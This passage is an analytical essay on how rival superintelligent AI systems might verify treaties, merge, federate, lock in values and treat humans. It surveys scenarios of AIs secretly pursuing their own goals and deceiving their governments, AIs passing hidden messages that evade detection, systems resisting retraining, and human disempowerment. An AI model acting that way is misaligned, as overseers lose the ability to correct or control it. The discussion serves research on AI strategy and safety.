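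The countries don't know what their representatives will do, but they can agree to send only unarmed leaders and tell the representatives to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face a choice with the same structure as before, so they should make the same decisions. If they would have gone to war, the leaders now clash instead, and each country gets 1 rather than −3.

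In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert with probability 1/4, so the probability of war is 1/16. Each country's expected payoff is 0.75, compared with 1 under the new instructions. An AI system could use the same method by sending a negotiator that treated a simulated war as if it were real.

The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the rival does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It also requires verification, because a country that secretly sent an army against an unarmed rival would get 5 and leave the rival with −5. Each country's instructions must therefore take effect only if the other's match. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises others can check afterwards. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility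 Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) instead has the programs renegotiate, switching to an outcome that is better for both if their original choices would clash.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how an outsider could help in the game of chicken above. The players write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and let the result determine what they do. If both write "dare", they both actually swerve, which gives them 6 in total, and then pay the outsider 24. Each is left with −9, exactly as in a crash, so neither has a reason to write anything other than what they would have done in the original game. The difference is that nobody crashes and the outsider gets the payment.

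If the outsider expects each player to write "dare" one time in six, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, the players' promise is worth 2/3. The outsider can pay them that much in advance, which raises their combined expected payoff from 5.33 to 6, the highest total the game allows. Two superintelligences that controlled everything between them would have no outsider to make this bargain with.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each of several sizes to see how often safe Pareto improvements exist. These improvements were available much more often when the players could pay each other than with earlier methods. However, payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use. The players could start another commitment race over that choice, although they can still play the original game if they fail to agree on any improvement.

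### Which methods carry over from treaties between states

States that agreed not to build superintelligence would also need to verify each other's promises. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent methods for overseeing projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. They combine these with a search for hidden data centres. Some would be more useful than others between two AI systems:

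| Method | Use between two AI systems |
|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Useful if neither system could have tampered with the chips |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Useful if both systems had checked the devices |
| Sensors that measure power use and other physical signs | Useful, because any system needs electricity |
| Whistleblowers | Little use, unless parts of a system had goals of their own |
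| Interviews with staff | Little use if a system can rehearse or rewrite every answer |
| Spying | Useful, but a rival might mistake it for preparation for an attack |

Counting chips and inspecting sites would carry over best to agreements between AI systems, because both depend on physical facts that any AI system would find hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting how fast chips can exchange data, so that they can run existing AI models but can't easily train large new ones. Inspectors could also monitor a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic from outside. The International Atomic Energy Agency already supplements its inspections of nuclear sites with round-the-clock surveillance.

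The opponent would be much more capable than a state, though. Baker and colleagues expect that even states could get around the technical verification methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build methods highly capable AI systems can't defeat. Two superintelligences could build better monitoring equipment than any government, but each would also be better at deceiving the other's equipment.

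The trade-off between verification and security may also be worse for AI systems. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that it would be mild for a treaty against superintelligence. A project to build one would need enormous data centres that rivals could see from outside, and it would probably look different from civilian AI work. A state's economy would not depend on the project until it succeeded. But a superintelligence that already ran its own factories and weapons would be much harder to inspect without revealing military secrets.

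How reliable inspections must be depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (their printed table appears to swap these two values). A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

If racing alone were worth 12, each state would be tempted to race even if it were certain that the other would hold back. If a state caught racing ended up with 1, because the other would then race too, inspections would need at least an 18 per cent chance of catching it in time to deter it from racing. If racing alone were worth 100, they would need a 91 per cent chance. Katzke and Futerman set the value of racing alone so low partly because a state might lose control of the superintelligence it built.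 Two AI systems that trusted their own successors would have less to fear from racing, so they might need far more reliable inspections than states would.

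## Federation and merger

Two AI systems that can check each other's promises may not have to remain rivals. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but someone has to supervise the people who run the merged company, because those people have their own aims.

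AI systems could avoid this lasting burden by merging. They would build a third system that maximises a weighted average of their goals and give it all their information and property. Each would need to check only once, during construction, that the new system had the agreed goals. Dai thinks this would be much easier than proving what program an existing system is running, and suggests that any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a singleton. Some writers call an agreement to pursue such a mixture of goals a "value handshake".

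The handover would be dangerous, since a system that gave up its weapons first would be defenseless against its rival. The two systems could build the successor at a site they both monitor, and transfer their property to it in small steps. They could also program it to serve only the system that hands over its share if the other fails to, so that neither gains by holding back.

Systems that can't merge in this way could each rewrite themselves to pursue the combined goal. But they might need a trusted third party to check the rewriting, and Dai points out that when only two blocs remain, there is no third party. The process might then stop at two blocs instead of one.

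### What the successor would do

Suppose A and B have resources worth 1 between them, and the successor maximises w times A's utility plus (1 − w) times B's. Let x be the share that it devotes to A's goals. If each side's utility equals its share, the successor maximises

wx + (1 − w)(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)x.

If w is above one half, this total grows with x, so A gets everything. If w is below one half, B gets everything. At exactly one half, the total is the same however the successor divides the resources. A system that expected to get nothing would refuse to merge, so the two would have to agree on a fixed division or a lottery.

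Some pairs of goals cannot both be met by dividing resources. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagines one system that wants at least 60 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples. Each considers anything less worthless, so an equal split would satisfy neither. A successor that added the two goals together would pursue whichever had the better chance of success, even if the difference was tiny. Both systems might accept a successor that tossed a coin to choose between the goals. But under standard decision theory, a rational agent never prefers a coin toss between two outcomes to both of the outcomes themselves. Dai therefore concludes that two rational systems may be willing to merge only into a system that is irrational by that standard.

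The all-or-nothing result need not hold if the two sides value resources differently. Suppose half of all galaxies are worth 1.2 each to A and 0.8 to B, and the other half are worth 0.8 to A and 1.2 to B. For any w between 0.4 and 0.6, the successor gives each side the galaxies it values more, which leaves both 20 per cent better off than if each had taken half of each kind.

It also softens if extra resources matter less to a system the more it has. If utility is the square root of resources, the successor gives A the share

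x = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²).

| w | A's share if utility is linear | A's share if utility is the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 31% |
| 0.5 | any share | 50% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 94% |

Systems may also refuse to merge because they disagree about facts. In another of Dai's examples, two systems find an alien safe with a combination lock. The contents are worth 3 to each system, and each attempt costs a dollar that could otherwise buy something worth 2. Each system is 90 per cent sure of a different combination, so on its own it would expect 2.7 from trying. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 from trying it, and leave the safe shut. Knowing this, neither system would merge. They might do better with a successor that tried both combinations and then gave more weight to the goals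 of whichever parent had been right.

### How power would set the weights

Critics objected that the hard part of cooperation is deciding how to split the gains, and that AI systems would quarrel over w. Dai replied that enforcement is usually the bigger obstacle. Rivals could draw lots instead of fighting, but the loser could still go to war, as in Powell's lottery. A merger solves this problem because both sides hand over everything before the successor draws lots.

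The threat of war limits w, although enforcement doesn't determine it. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6, each side values its resources at the square root of its share, and each would lose 0.1 units of value by fighting. Both then prefer a merger to war if w is between about 0.37 and 0.76. The Nash bargaining solution, a common rule for choosing within such a range, maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they could expect from war. Here it gives A about 60 per cent of the resources, which corresponds to a w of 0.55.

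A side's share depends on the damage it can do as well as its chance of winning. If B had a weapon that raised A's loss from fighting to 0.3 but left B's chance of winning at 40 per cent, each side would expect 0.3 from war, and the same rule would split the resources equally.

Each system seems to have a reason to build terrible weapons before negotiating a merger. The systems could avoid an arms race by predicting how it would end and merging immediately on the terms that outcome would produce. But they would have to agree on the prediction, and each would have a reason to exaggerate what it could build.

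A system might also change its goals to get better terms. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI system may gain by rewriting its goals if others can at least partly observe them and will treat it better as a result. For example, it might make itself hate giving in to blackmail. Similarly, a system about to merge could make itself prefer fighting to accepting a small share, and then show its rival the new goals.

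Dai suggested basing the terms on each system's real goals, which a superintelligent rival might work out from how the system was trained. A critic doubted this, because a system of equal intelligence would be as good at hiding its goals as its rival was at finding them.

### Systems that accept human correction

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people shut it down or change how it works. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that such a system may be unable to merge with one that isn't corrigible, or with one that answers to different people.

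Suppose A's owners keep the right to correct the successor, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that they use it to remove B's goals. Those goals would then have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, so B would probably refuse to merge or demand a much higher weight. If the owners give up the right, they lose the protection they wanted when they made A corrigible. Systems without such owners could merge with one another and outgrow A, and developers who feared this might make their systems less corrigible.

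A federation would be easier for A to join, because the shared institution could limit what A does to other members and let A's owners correct the rest of its behavior. The other members would still have to consider that the owners might order A to leave.

Owners could also get many of the benefits of a merger by copying one system. Dai's sequel, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, points out that copies of a single AI could take over much larger parts of the economy than any company runs today. The copies could all answer to one person, and nobody would need to write their goals down as a formula. But one person's mistakes, or one flaw in the original, would affect every copy.

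### Consensus-1

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings, and a jointly built system called Consensus-1 appears in both. In one ending, the leading American and Chinese systems secretly pursue their own goals. They persuade their governments to end an arms race by replacing both systems with Consensus-1, which is supposed to care about both countries but actually inherits the two systems' goals. This merger leaves no rival that could protect people when Consensus-1 later kills almost all of them.

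The other ending is closer to a federation. The American system, Safer-4, serves its owners, while the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, has goals of its own. They agree to a treaty that divides the resources of space and gives the larger share to the stronger American side, and they design Consensus-1 to enforce it. This duty overrides any later orders or attempts to retrain Consensus-1.

Both countries then gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. *AI 2027* considers what would happen if one side broke the deal when 30 per cent of its chips had been replaced. If each side has 100 units of equal strength, the side that cheats would control 70 and have to fight the 30 it had already converted, as well as its rival's 100. At the halfway point, it would have 50 against 150. Cheating in secret is also risky, because Consensus-1, running on the country's own converted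 chips, would search for its hidden data centres.

The early stages offer much less protection. When only 5 per cent of the chips are new, a side that cheats has 95 units against 105. The two sides can reduce this danger by replacing the most important chips first.

All of this depends on giving Consensus-1 the agreed goals. According to *AI 2027*, this is impossible today but will be easy once developers know how to align a superintelligence, because if they can align a system to a company's rules, they can also align it to a treaty. The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario is more cautious. In it, three systems build a Consensus-1 and are fairly sure, but not certain, that it has the agreed goals. They also need almost a year to make enough of the new chips. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power to stop anyone from cheating.

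That scenario shows how much attitudes to war can affect the division of resources. Deep-2 gets half of space, and its ally Agent-4 gets a quarter. Elara-3, which acts for the United States and its allies, gets the remaining quarter, although Deep-2 and Agent-4 put their own chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. Elara-3 accepts because it wants to avoid deaths in a war and would rather have a small share than risk everything. In effect, its concern for people makes war worse for it, as B's weapon did for A.

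### What holds a federation together

A merger leaves nobody to rebel. The members of a federation keep their own goals and property, and probably some weapons. As an illustration, suppose three equally strong systems each hold a third of the resources. Any two can always defeat the third, but war destroys a fraction d of everything. If two of them attack and share what is left, each gets (1 − d)/2. An equal split survives only if this is no more than a third:

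(1 − d)/2 ≤ 1/3, so d ≥ 1/3.

No other split is more stable. If the three divided the resources 50–25–25, for example, the two smaller members would gain by attacking the largest unless war destroyed at least half of the total.

All three have a reason to prevent such attacks. If war destroys a tenth of the resources and each system is equally likely to be the victim, each has a two-in-three chance of ending up with 45 per cent. Its expected share is 30 per cent, less than the third it already has.

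A shared institution with its own forces could protect the split. Suppose it controls a share e of all military strength, the three members have equal parts of the rest, and the stronger side always wins. The institution and the victim can defeat two attackers if

e + (1 − e)/3 > 2(1 − e)/3,

which means that e must be above one quarter. If e is also below one half, the three members can still overthrow the institution by acting together. With ten members, an institution that could protect any one of them from the other nine would need more than 44 per cent of all military strength, so the safe range is much narrower.

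The same calculation shows why it would be dangerous for one member to capture the institution. If the institution and one member can together defeat the other two, a member that gains control of the institution can conquer them. It might gain control by hiding a flaw in the institution's code during construction, or by hacking it later. Consensus-1 guards against later interference by refusing new orders about the treaty, but this wouldn't help if the flaw was there from the start.

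### Unequal growth and secession

Even an honest institution may become too weak. Suppose three members start with equal strength, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the others grow by 8 per cent. Without an institution, the fastest-growing member is as strong as the other two combined after about 38 years. If an institution always has a third of all military strength, the fastest-growing member takes about 98 years to match the other two and the institution combined, so the institution delays the problem by about 60 years but doesn't solve it.

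The others may not wait that long. Miller and colleagues introduce their argument with a story in which members of a coalition expect any partner that becomes more intelligent to find better ways of betraying them. Each member therefore uses much of its added intelligence to change its goals so that the others will trust it, whether or not they should.

A federation could limit growth, as the "speed limit" on AI development does in the AI Futures Project's scenario, or regularly adjust members' shares to match their strength. A merger avoids the problem because w stays fixed and no members remain to outgrow one another. A declining system should therefore want to merge at once, while a rising one would rather wait. The rising system may still agree to merge early if its rival would otherwise attack.

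A member might also try to leave. One guess about interstellar war is that a star system could hold off an equally strong attacker using only a fifth of its own resources. If that is right, a federation would need the full strength of more than five such systems to force one to stay. Distant members would therefore have to find membership worthwhile to remain.

Suppose each system would have to spend 10 per cent of its income on defence without a federation. Inside one, it spends 4 per cent on defence and pays the federation a fee of 2 per cent, so every system gains. But a system that leaves while the others stay peaceful might still need only 4 per cent for defence, and it would save the fee. To prevent this, the federation could refuse to trade with or protect systems that leave.

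The right to leave also lets members escape from an institution that one of them has captured, and it may encourage cautious systems to join. But a system planning an attack could leave to avoid inspection.

### Shared law and property rights

Some proposals rely on law instead of shared goals. In a passage quoted in Dai's post, Hanson compares a future with many far more capable robots to a country where one plans to retire. A retired person has few skills to offer and mostly needs neighbours who respect property rights. Hanson argues that people could prosper if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws they applied to people. Dai answers that AI systems able to merge would not need such laws, so trying to preserve today's laws for that purpose would probably be futile.

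Dai's answer assumes that merging is easy. Critics pointed out that a system's goals may be spread throughout its neural network and impossible to separate from the rest of it. Dai thought that systems with separable goals might then win, because they could combine with one another. But if separable goals made a system much less capable, law might be more useful than merging. Members of a legal order only need to check whether the others follow the rules, not find a formula that combines everyone's goals.

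Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* proposes a shared framework in which many AI systems cooperate voluntarily. Each system would pursue its own goals, trade with the others and help keep them in check. A system that is small compared with the whole has reason to uphold the rules, because they let it benefit from everyone else's work. But it may lose that reason if it grows large enough to take what it wants.

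Foresight Institute takes the United States Constitution as a model because its designers tried to avoid tyranny rather than build an ideal government. They gave each official only the powers the job required, set institutions against one another, and accepted that this would make government slower. An AI federation could likewise let one body detect violations, another judge them, and a third use force. A member would then have to capture several bodies to control the federation.

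This protection fails if the separate bodies secretly work together. Foresight Institute describes a study by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI with inside information about Microsoft was not supposed to reveal it but was allowed to discuss the weather. When asked for investment advice, it wrote about clouds on the horizon. A second AI recognised the hidden warning and changed its investment decision. AI officials might send each other similar messages that no member could detect.

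### A stalemate or a singleton

A successful federation can be both a stalemate, because no member expects to gain by attacking, and a singleton, because one institution has the final say. Peace depends on what that institution would do to an attacker, rather than on what each rival could do, as in an ordinary stalemate. A weak member can therefore be safe without large forces of its own.

In a borderline version of the three-member example, an institution with 30 per cent of all military strength can stop any two members with the third's help, but can't resist all three. To outsiders, the whole federation might still look like one agent. *AGIs as collectives* makes a similar point about people and chimpanzees, arguing that no single human was intelligent enough to take over the world, but millions of people who learned from one another were.

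How much diversity survives depends on what the institution controls. If it only prevents attacks, members can run their territories very differently and try ideas that others think foolish. A merged successor could run such experiments only if its combined goals favoured them.

A loose rivalry wouldn't necessarily preserve more diversity. Miller and colleagues expect thousands of competing systems to give up more and more of their original goals to influence one another, until they all have nearly the same goals. A federation that ended this competition could let its members keep their differences.

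Federation also makes some mistakes less harmful. If a merged successor has a serious flaw in its goals, that flaw harms the whole future, whereas the sound members of a federation may be able to contain a flawed one. But the institution that polices the members may also be flawed. If it is as likely to be flawed as a merged successor, and is strong enough to overpower all the members, federation may be little safer than merger.

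An institution that members can correct would reduce this risk. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe, sets out what Kokotajlo's team thinks should happen instead of the events in its earlier scenario. In it, the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040, spreads its power widely and keeps the process reversible. Consensus-1, by contrast, puts its treaty above all later orders, which prevents traitors from overriding it but also prevents anyone who discovers that it was a mistake from correcting it.

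A federation could allow changes if enough members agreed. If eight of ten had to approve, a would-be tyrant would need to win over seven others. But any three members that benefited from a mistake could prevent the rest from correcting it.

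## How a stalemate could become permanent, and what people would have in it

If the members of a federation could never change its rules, the federation might keep the peace, but it would also preserve its founders' mistakes. Human governments have seldom had this problem for long, because rulers die, their heirs want different things, and invaders or new technologies upset the balance of power. AI systems don't age, can copy themselves exactly and may one day run out of new technologies to invent. A stalemate between them could therefore lead to lock-in, a situation that lasts a very long time and is hard to reverse.

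*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought, 2023) argues that once AI can do everything people can, it will be feasible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The paper doesn't predict that anyone will build one. Such an institution would have to preserve its goal, keep the AI systems that run it loyal to that goal, and survive attempts to overthrow it.

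### How an institution could keep its goal

Written rules don't last, because they leave too many questions unanswered. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral question that a new technology has raised. An institution could instead store a whole mind, such as a digital copy of a founder's brain or an AI system that had discussed thousands of hard cases with the founders.

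Copying can protect that mind from decay. Suppose each stored copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of changing before the next check. If the institution keeps three copies and uses the value that most of them share, the chance of an error is 0.03 per cent. With eleven copies, it is less than one in two billion. Calculations can use the same method, with several machines performing each step and passing on the most common answer. A calculation with a trillion steps needs only about twice as many machines per step as one with a million. This method fails if one accident destroys every copy, so the institution would keep copies on several continents and later on several planets.

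Loyalty is harder to guarantee, because a system that acts in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its goals even if its hardware never makes an error. To limit this, the institution could regularly reset its systems to a state it had already tested. It could also start fresh copies of the original mind to judge difficult cases, giving each copy the evidence in a different order. If nine judges each have an independent 10 per cent chance of drifting from the original goal, the chance that most of them drift is about 0.09 per cent.

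A vote doesn't protect against an argument that persuades all nine voters. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could keep its systems away from such arguments. In the extreme case, it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

The last requirement is power, and Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then assign a loyal AI system to watch every person, although it would probably only need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, becoming a rival power or escaping into unclaimed space. Natural disasters would threaten it less than they threaten people. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk to humanity from such disasters at about one in 10,000 per century, or about 63 per cent over a million years. But the main danger from a large asteroid or volcano is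 dust that blocks sunlight, and an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about loyalty, because nobody can list every way a learning system's goals might drift. They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so without any progress. Over longer periods, it might meet equally strong aliens.

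### What rivals could make permanent

Several rivals could each store their goals this way, but it would be harder for them to stay loyal to those goals and to prevent disruption.

| Requirement | One dominant institution | Rivals bound by a treaty | Rivals held by deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the goal | Feasible | Feasible for each rival and for the treaty | Feasible for each rival |
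| Prevent drift | Can afford slow checks and can halt risky research | Can do the same if all accept the same limits | Slow checks may let a rival get ahead |
| Prevent disruption | Overwhelming force | Enforcers on every side that are loyal to the treaty | Defences that no later invention can defeat |

A dominant institution can use inefficient AI systems because it can ban better ones. Rivals that merely deter each other can't ban each other's systems, so if one of them resets its own every week or refuses to study some branch of physics, another may find a weapon that it missed.

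Outsiders can also change a society without attacking it. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Japan gave up guns almost completely during its isolation but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

A treaty could remove much of this pressure. Forethought suggests that two countries could bind all their military and police AI to one agreement, similar to Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*. The treaty might fix only the borders, or also what each side may build, study and teach.

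Without a treaty, a permanent stalemate would require defence to have a permanent advantage. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. Forethought argues that this pattern could stop at technological maturity, when all major technologies have been discovered. If defence has the advantage at that point, as it may between stars, the first settlers could keep their territory indefinitely.

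A stalemate is likely to be permanent only if its chance of failing each year is extremely small. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, it can have at most about a one-in-ten-million chance of failing each year. If that yearly chance is one in 10,000, the stalemate has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting a million.

A stalemate need not be highly reliable from the start to become permanent. Forethought calls it "lock-in escape velocity" when rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Suppose the risk of failure is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one. The chance that the arrangement never fails is then 81 per cent. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, the chance of surviving the first ten periods, or about 10,000 years, is only 35 per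 cent. Two rivals could reach escape velocity together if they used each period of peace to improve their inspections and defences, but the risk might rise if they used it to develop new weapons.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that the philosopher William MacAskill mixes up two ways values might stop changing. One immortal power could take over and forbid change, or competition in a stable universe could make the fittest values the most common. A permanent stalemate is a third possibility. No single power would rule and competition for territory would have ended, so each rival may keep the values it held when the borders became secure, even if they are not especially fit.

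### When a frozen division is bad

Even if borders become permanent, what happens inside them can still change. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist all changes except those from sources it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. A division is more dangerous if it also preserves values that nobody had time to examine.

For systems with good values, a division works like insurance. Suppose they hold a tenth of all power, and their chance of winning a war equals their share. Fighting gives them a one-in-ten chance of controlling everything, while a division gives them a tenth for certain. If the value they create is proportional to their resources, the two options are equally good on average, apart from the damage of the war. If value grows with the square root of resources, the guaranteed tenth achieves 32 per cent of the maximum, compared with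 an average of 10 per cent from fighting. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) concludes from such cases that a small increase in the share that good values hold when settlement begins could slightly improve the whole future.

Trade could make a divided future better still. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one group that wants a free and happy society of a familiar kind and another that wants as much wellbeing as possible. If the first group took the Milky Way and the second took all the other reachable galaxies, each would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups can also share the same resources. If one values bliss and the other wisdom, they could create beings that are both blissful and wise. If such beings were 90 per cent as good as possible by each group's standards, both groups would get 90 per cent of what they could want, instead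 of the 50 per cent each would get from an equal split.

Some rivals have little to trade. If two systems both value resources in proportion to their quantity, and each considers the other's use of them worthless, neither can give up any resources without a proportional loss. Similar values may make trade harder. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods may gain less from trading with each other than either would from trading with a group that cares about the natural environment.

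A division also protects those who use their share to harm others, because if no attacker can cross a border, nobody can rescue the victims behind it. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the view that one wonderful civilisation could be nearly as good as any future can be, while a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad. On this view, if a few of the roughly 10^22 reachable star systems were devoted to suffering, they could outweigh everything good in the rest.

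### Threats that never end

Even a system that takes no pleasure in suffering might threaten to cause it. Suppose A could use 1 unit of its resources to create suffering that B considers as bad as losing 20 units of its own. If B thinks A is 50% likely to do it, B should be willing to hand over up to 10 units to prevent it. A could then make the same demand again. This kind of blackmail doesn't work on a system that cares about nobody outside itself, so such threats would tend to move resources from caring systems to callous ones.

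B could commit itself never to give in, but this could start a commitment race. If A had already committed itself to carrying out the threat, the suffering would happen. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that such failures could do enormous harm even if they were rare. If 1 per cent of all resources goes into carrying out threats, and each unit of harm outweighs 99 units of good, the harm cancels the good the other 99 per cent could do.

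Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether rivals would all accept a legal system that prevented threats, or whether such a system would be stable. If it worked, they think trade could lead to a nearly ideal future on most of the moral views they consider. The exceptions are views on which value keeps growing in proportion to resources.

Strong defences can maintain a stalemate without anyone threatening harm, whereas deterrence by retaliation requires each side to stay ready to do terrible damage for as long as the stalemate lasts.

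### The loss of reform

New generations have often changed their society's morals because they did not fully share their parents' values. Forethought warns that this could stop once people can choose the values of their descendants and of the AI systems they build. People might also alter their own minds, perhaps to prove their loyalty, so that no evidence could change their religion or politics.

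Rivalry could encourage such choices. A system with an extremely persuasive rival may treat any new moral argument from that rival as a possible attack and refuse to listen. But a single world ruler also has reasons not to listen, and it has no neighbour whose success might embarrass it. A divided world would probably be better for reform than a dictatorship if ideas and people could still cross the borders.

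Making the future safer can also lower its expected value. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a strong world government that would reduce this century's risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but make the future 5 per cent less valuable for ever. The future would then be worth 95 per cent of its potential, compared with an expected 99 per cent without the government, so the government would do more harm than good. But if the same 1 per cent risk returned every century, the government would be the better choice, because the chance of surviving six centuries without it is only 94 per cent. A permanent treaty between AI systems involves the same choice. If the danger of war is likely to pass, it would be better to start with a treaty that expires unless its members renew it.

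### What people could bargain with

A stalemate between AI systems protects people only if at least one of the systems has a reason to leave them something. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) argues that self-interest could be reason enough. In Thompson's model, a superintelligence doesn't care about people but wants zinc, which people own. If people can punish theft, and are better off punishing it than tolerating it, the system buys the zinc. Thompson then makes the people in the model progressively weaker.

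In one version, people can't punish the system but can flee to a rival's territory. Each period, the system can take everything, or "skim" a smaller amount that makes it worthwhile for people to stay. Let S be what it gets by taking everything once, T what it gets each period by skimming, and s what it gets each period after people have fled. A unit received one period later is worth δ times as much to it. Skimming is better if

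T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the system skims if δ is at least 0.5. If δ is 0.9, skimming is worth 60 to it and taking everything is worth 28.

This version assumes that people can move some of their production across the border and that the rival will take less from them. Two equally greedy systems might instead agree to return anyone who fled, as Thompson allows when considering collusion. The systems might also control every means of travel available to people.

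Thompson argues that people trapped by one system would end up in the same condition, but for a different reason. People who have lost everything produce less afterwards, so a patient system would tax them and leave them enough to keep working. Thompson expects a system with no natural lifespan to be patient. The result could be slavery, but a patient owner would still provide food, healthcare and education where these increased output.

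In the last version of the model, the system has only one chance to take anything, and people respond by producing just enough to live on. The system can steal the little they have, ignore them, or pay them in advance to produce more. Suppose the goods it would pay for are worth E to the system if delivered immediately, but only β times E if it has to wait. If ignoring people is worth I, the system pays when β is at least I/E. For example, if E is 5 and I is 4, β must be at least 0.8. The model doesn't include the option of forcing people to work.

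Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people can't punish the system, they can't leave, and the system is impatient. But all these versions assume that the system wants something it can get more easily from people than by other means.

### If human labour adds almost nothing

Suppose the system can replace the people it robs with machines. What it gets after taking everything, s, then includes whatever those machines produce with the land, energy and materials that people used to have. With S still at 10 and T at 6, better machines raise the patience needed to protect people:

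| Income per period after taking everything (s) | Lowest δ at which people keep a share |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 5.9 | 0.98 |
| 6 or more | None |

Once machines produce as much as the tax on people brings in, people are no longer protected by an AI system's patience, however patient it is. If machines produce more than that, a patient system has a particularly strong reason to replace people, because it cares about all the future income it would lose by keeping them.

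Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. Even if a superintelligence is better than people at everything, it may prefer to use its computing power on interstellar engineering and leave zinc production to them. This shows that both sides can gain from trade as long as people exist and own what they need to live, but not that people's work is worth more than the resources that keep them alive. Suppose it takes 2,000 square metres of farmland to feed one person. Solar panels averaging 40 watts per square metre on that land would supply 80 kilowatts, enough to run 80 one-kilowatt robots. A system free to take the land would keep the person only if that person was more useful than the 80 robots.

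Thompson also considers a self-sufficient system that harms people only as a side effect, for example through pollution, and suggests they could pay it to stop. Greater harm would make people willing to pay more, but it wouldn't increase what they could pay.

A stalemate might still help people whose labour is worthless if one of the rival systems cared about them and could defend its share of resources. That system would need to keep up with the others. This may be harder if its owners can correct it, because systems without such owners may merge with one another and leave it out.

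### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using trade to prevent conflict before AI systems become so dominant. They argue that present law leaves people and AI systems with conflicting goals in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other. They would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. Each side could then profit from many small deals, and would lose that income if it attacked.

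Suppose each side gets 3 units a year if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0, so attacking is better whatever the other side does. If legal trade gives each side 2 more units a year during peace, each gets 5 from peace and would get less by attacking a peaceful partner. Each still does better by attacking if it expects an attack, so it will keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to keep it too.

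The gains from trade must also last. If they fall to half a unit because AI systems no longer need much from people, peace is worth only 3.5 and attacking becomes the better choice again. People who saw this coming might attack early, as a declining state might. The rights could therefore be most useful while AI systems have a lot to offer but still depend on people for factories, repairs or electricity.

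The rights also need an enforcer. Human courts could enforce a contract with a moderately capable system, but not with a superintelligence that could ignore them. If superintelligences enforced property law on one another, people would benefit only if the same law also covered people, as Hanson hopes.

### A comfortable life on almost nothing

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, by Nesov, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, starts from the assumption that people will have no economic value to superintelligent systems. Nesov sees some comfort in this, because farm animals suffer when people profit from using them, and advanced AI systems would have no such reason to exploit people. Keeping humanity alive and comfortable would also take very few of these systems' resources. They would need to care only slightly, perhaps as much as people would care about a civilisation of intelligent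 octopuses that they could save at no risk and with almost no effort. Nesov thinks training on human writing might give AI systems at least that much concern.

In the long run, the systems would give up very little by leaving people Earth and its sunlight. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, and Nesov puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion. But people would have lost almost everything they might otherwise have had. Nobody could grow into a mind as powerful as the systems in charge, and people's small store of energy would run out sooner than a larger one. If the systems' borders were secure and their goals never changed, people could not win back a larger share.

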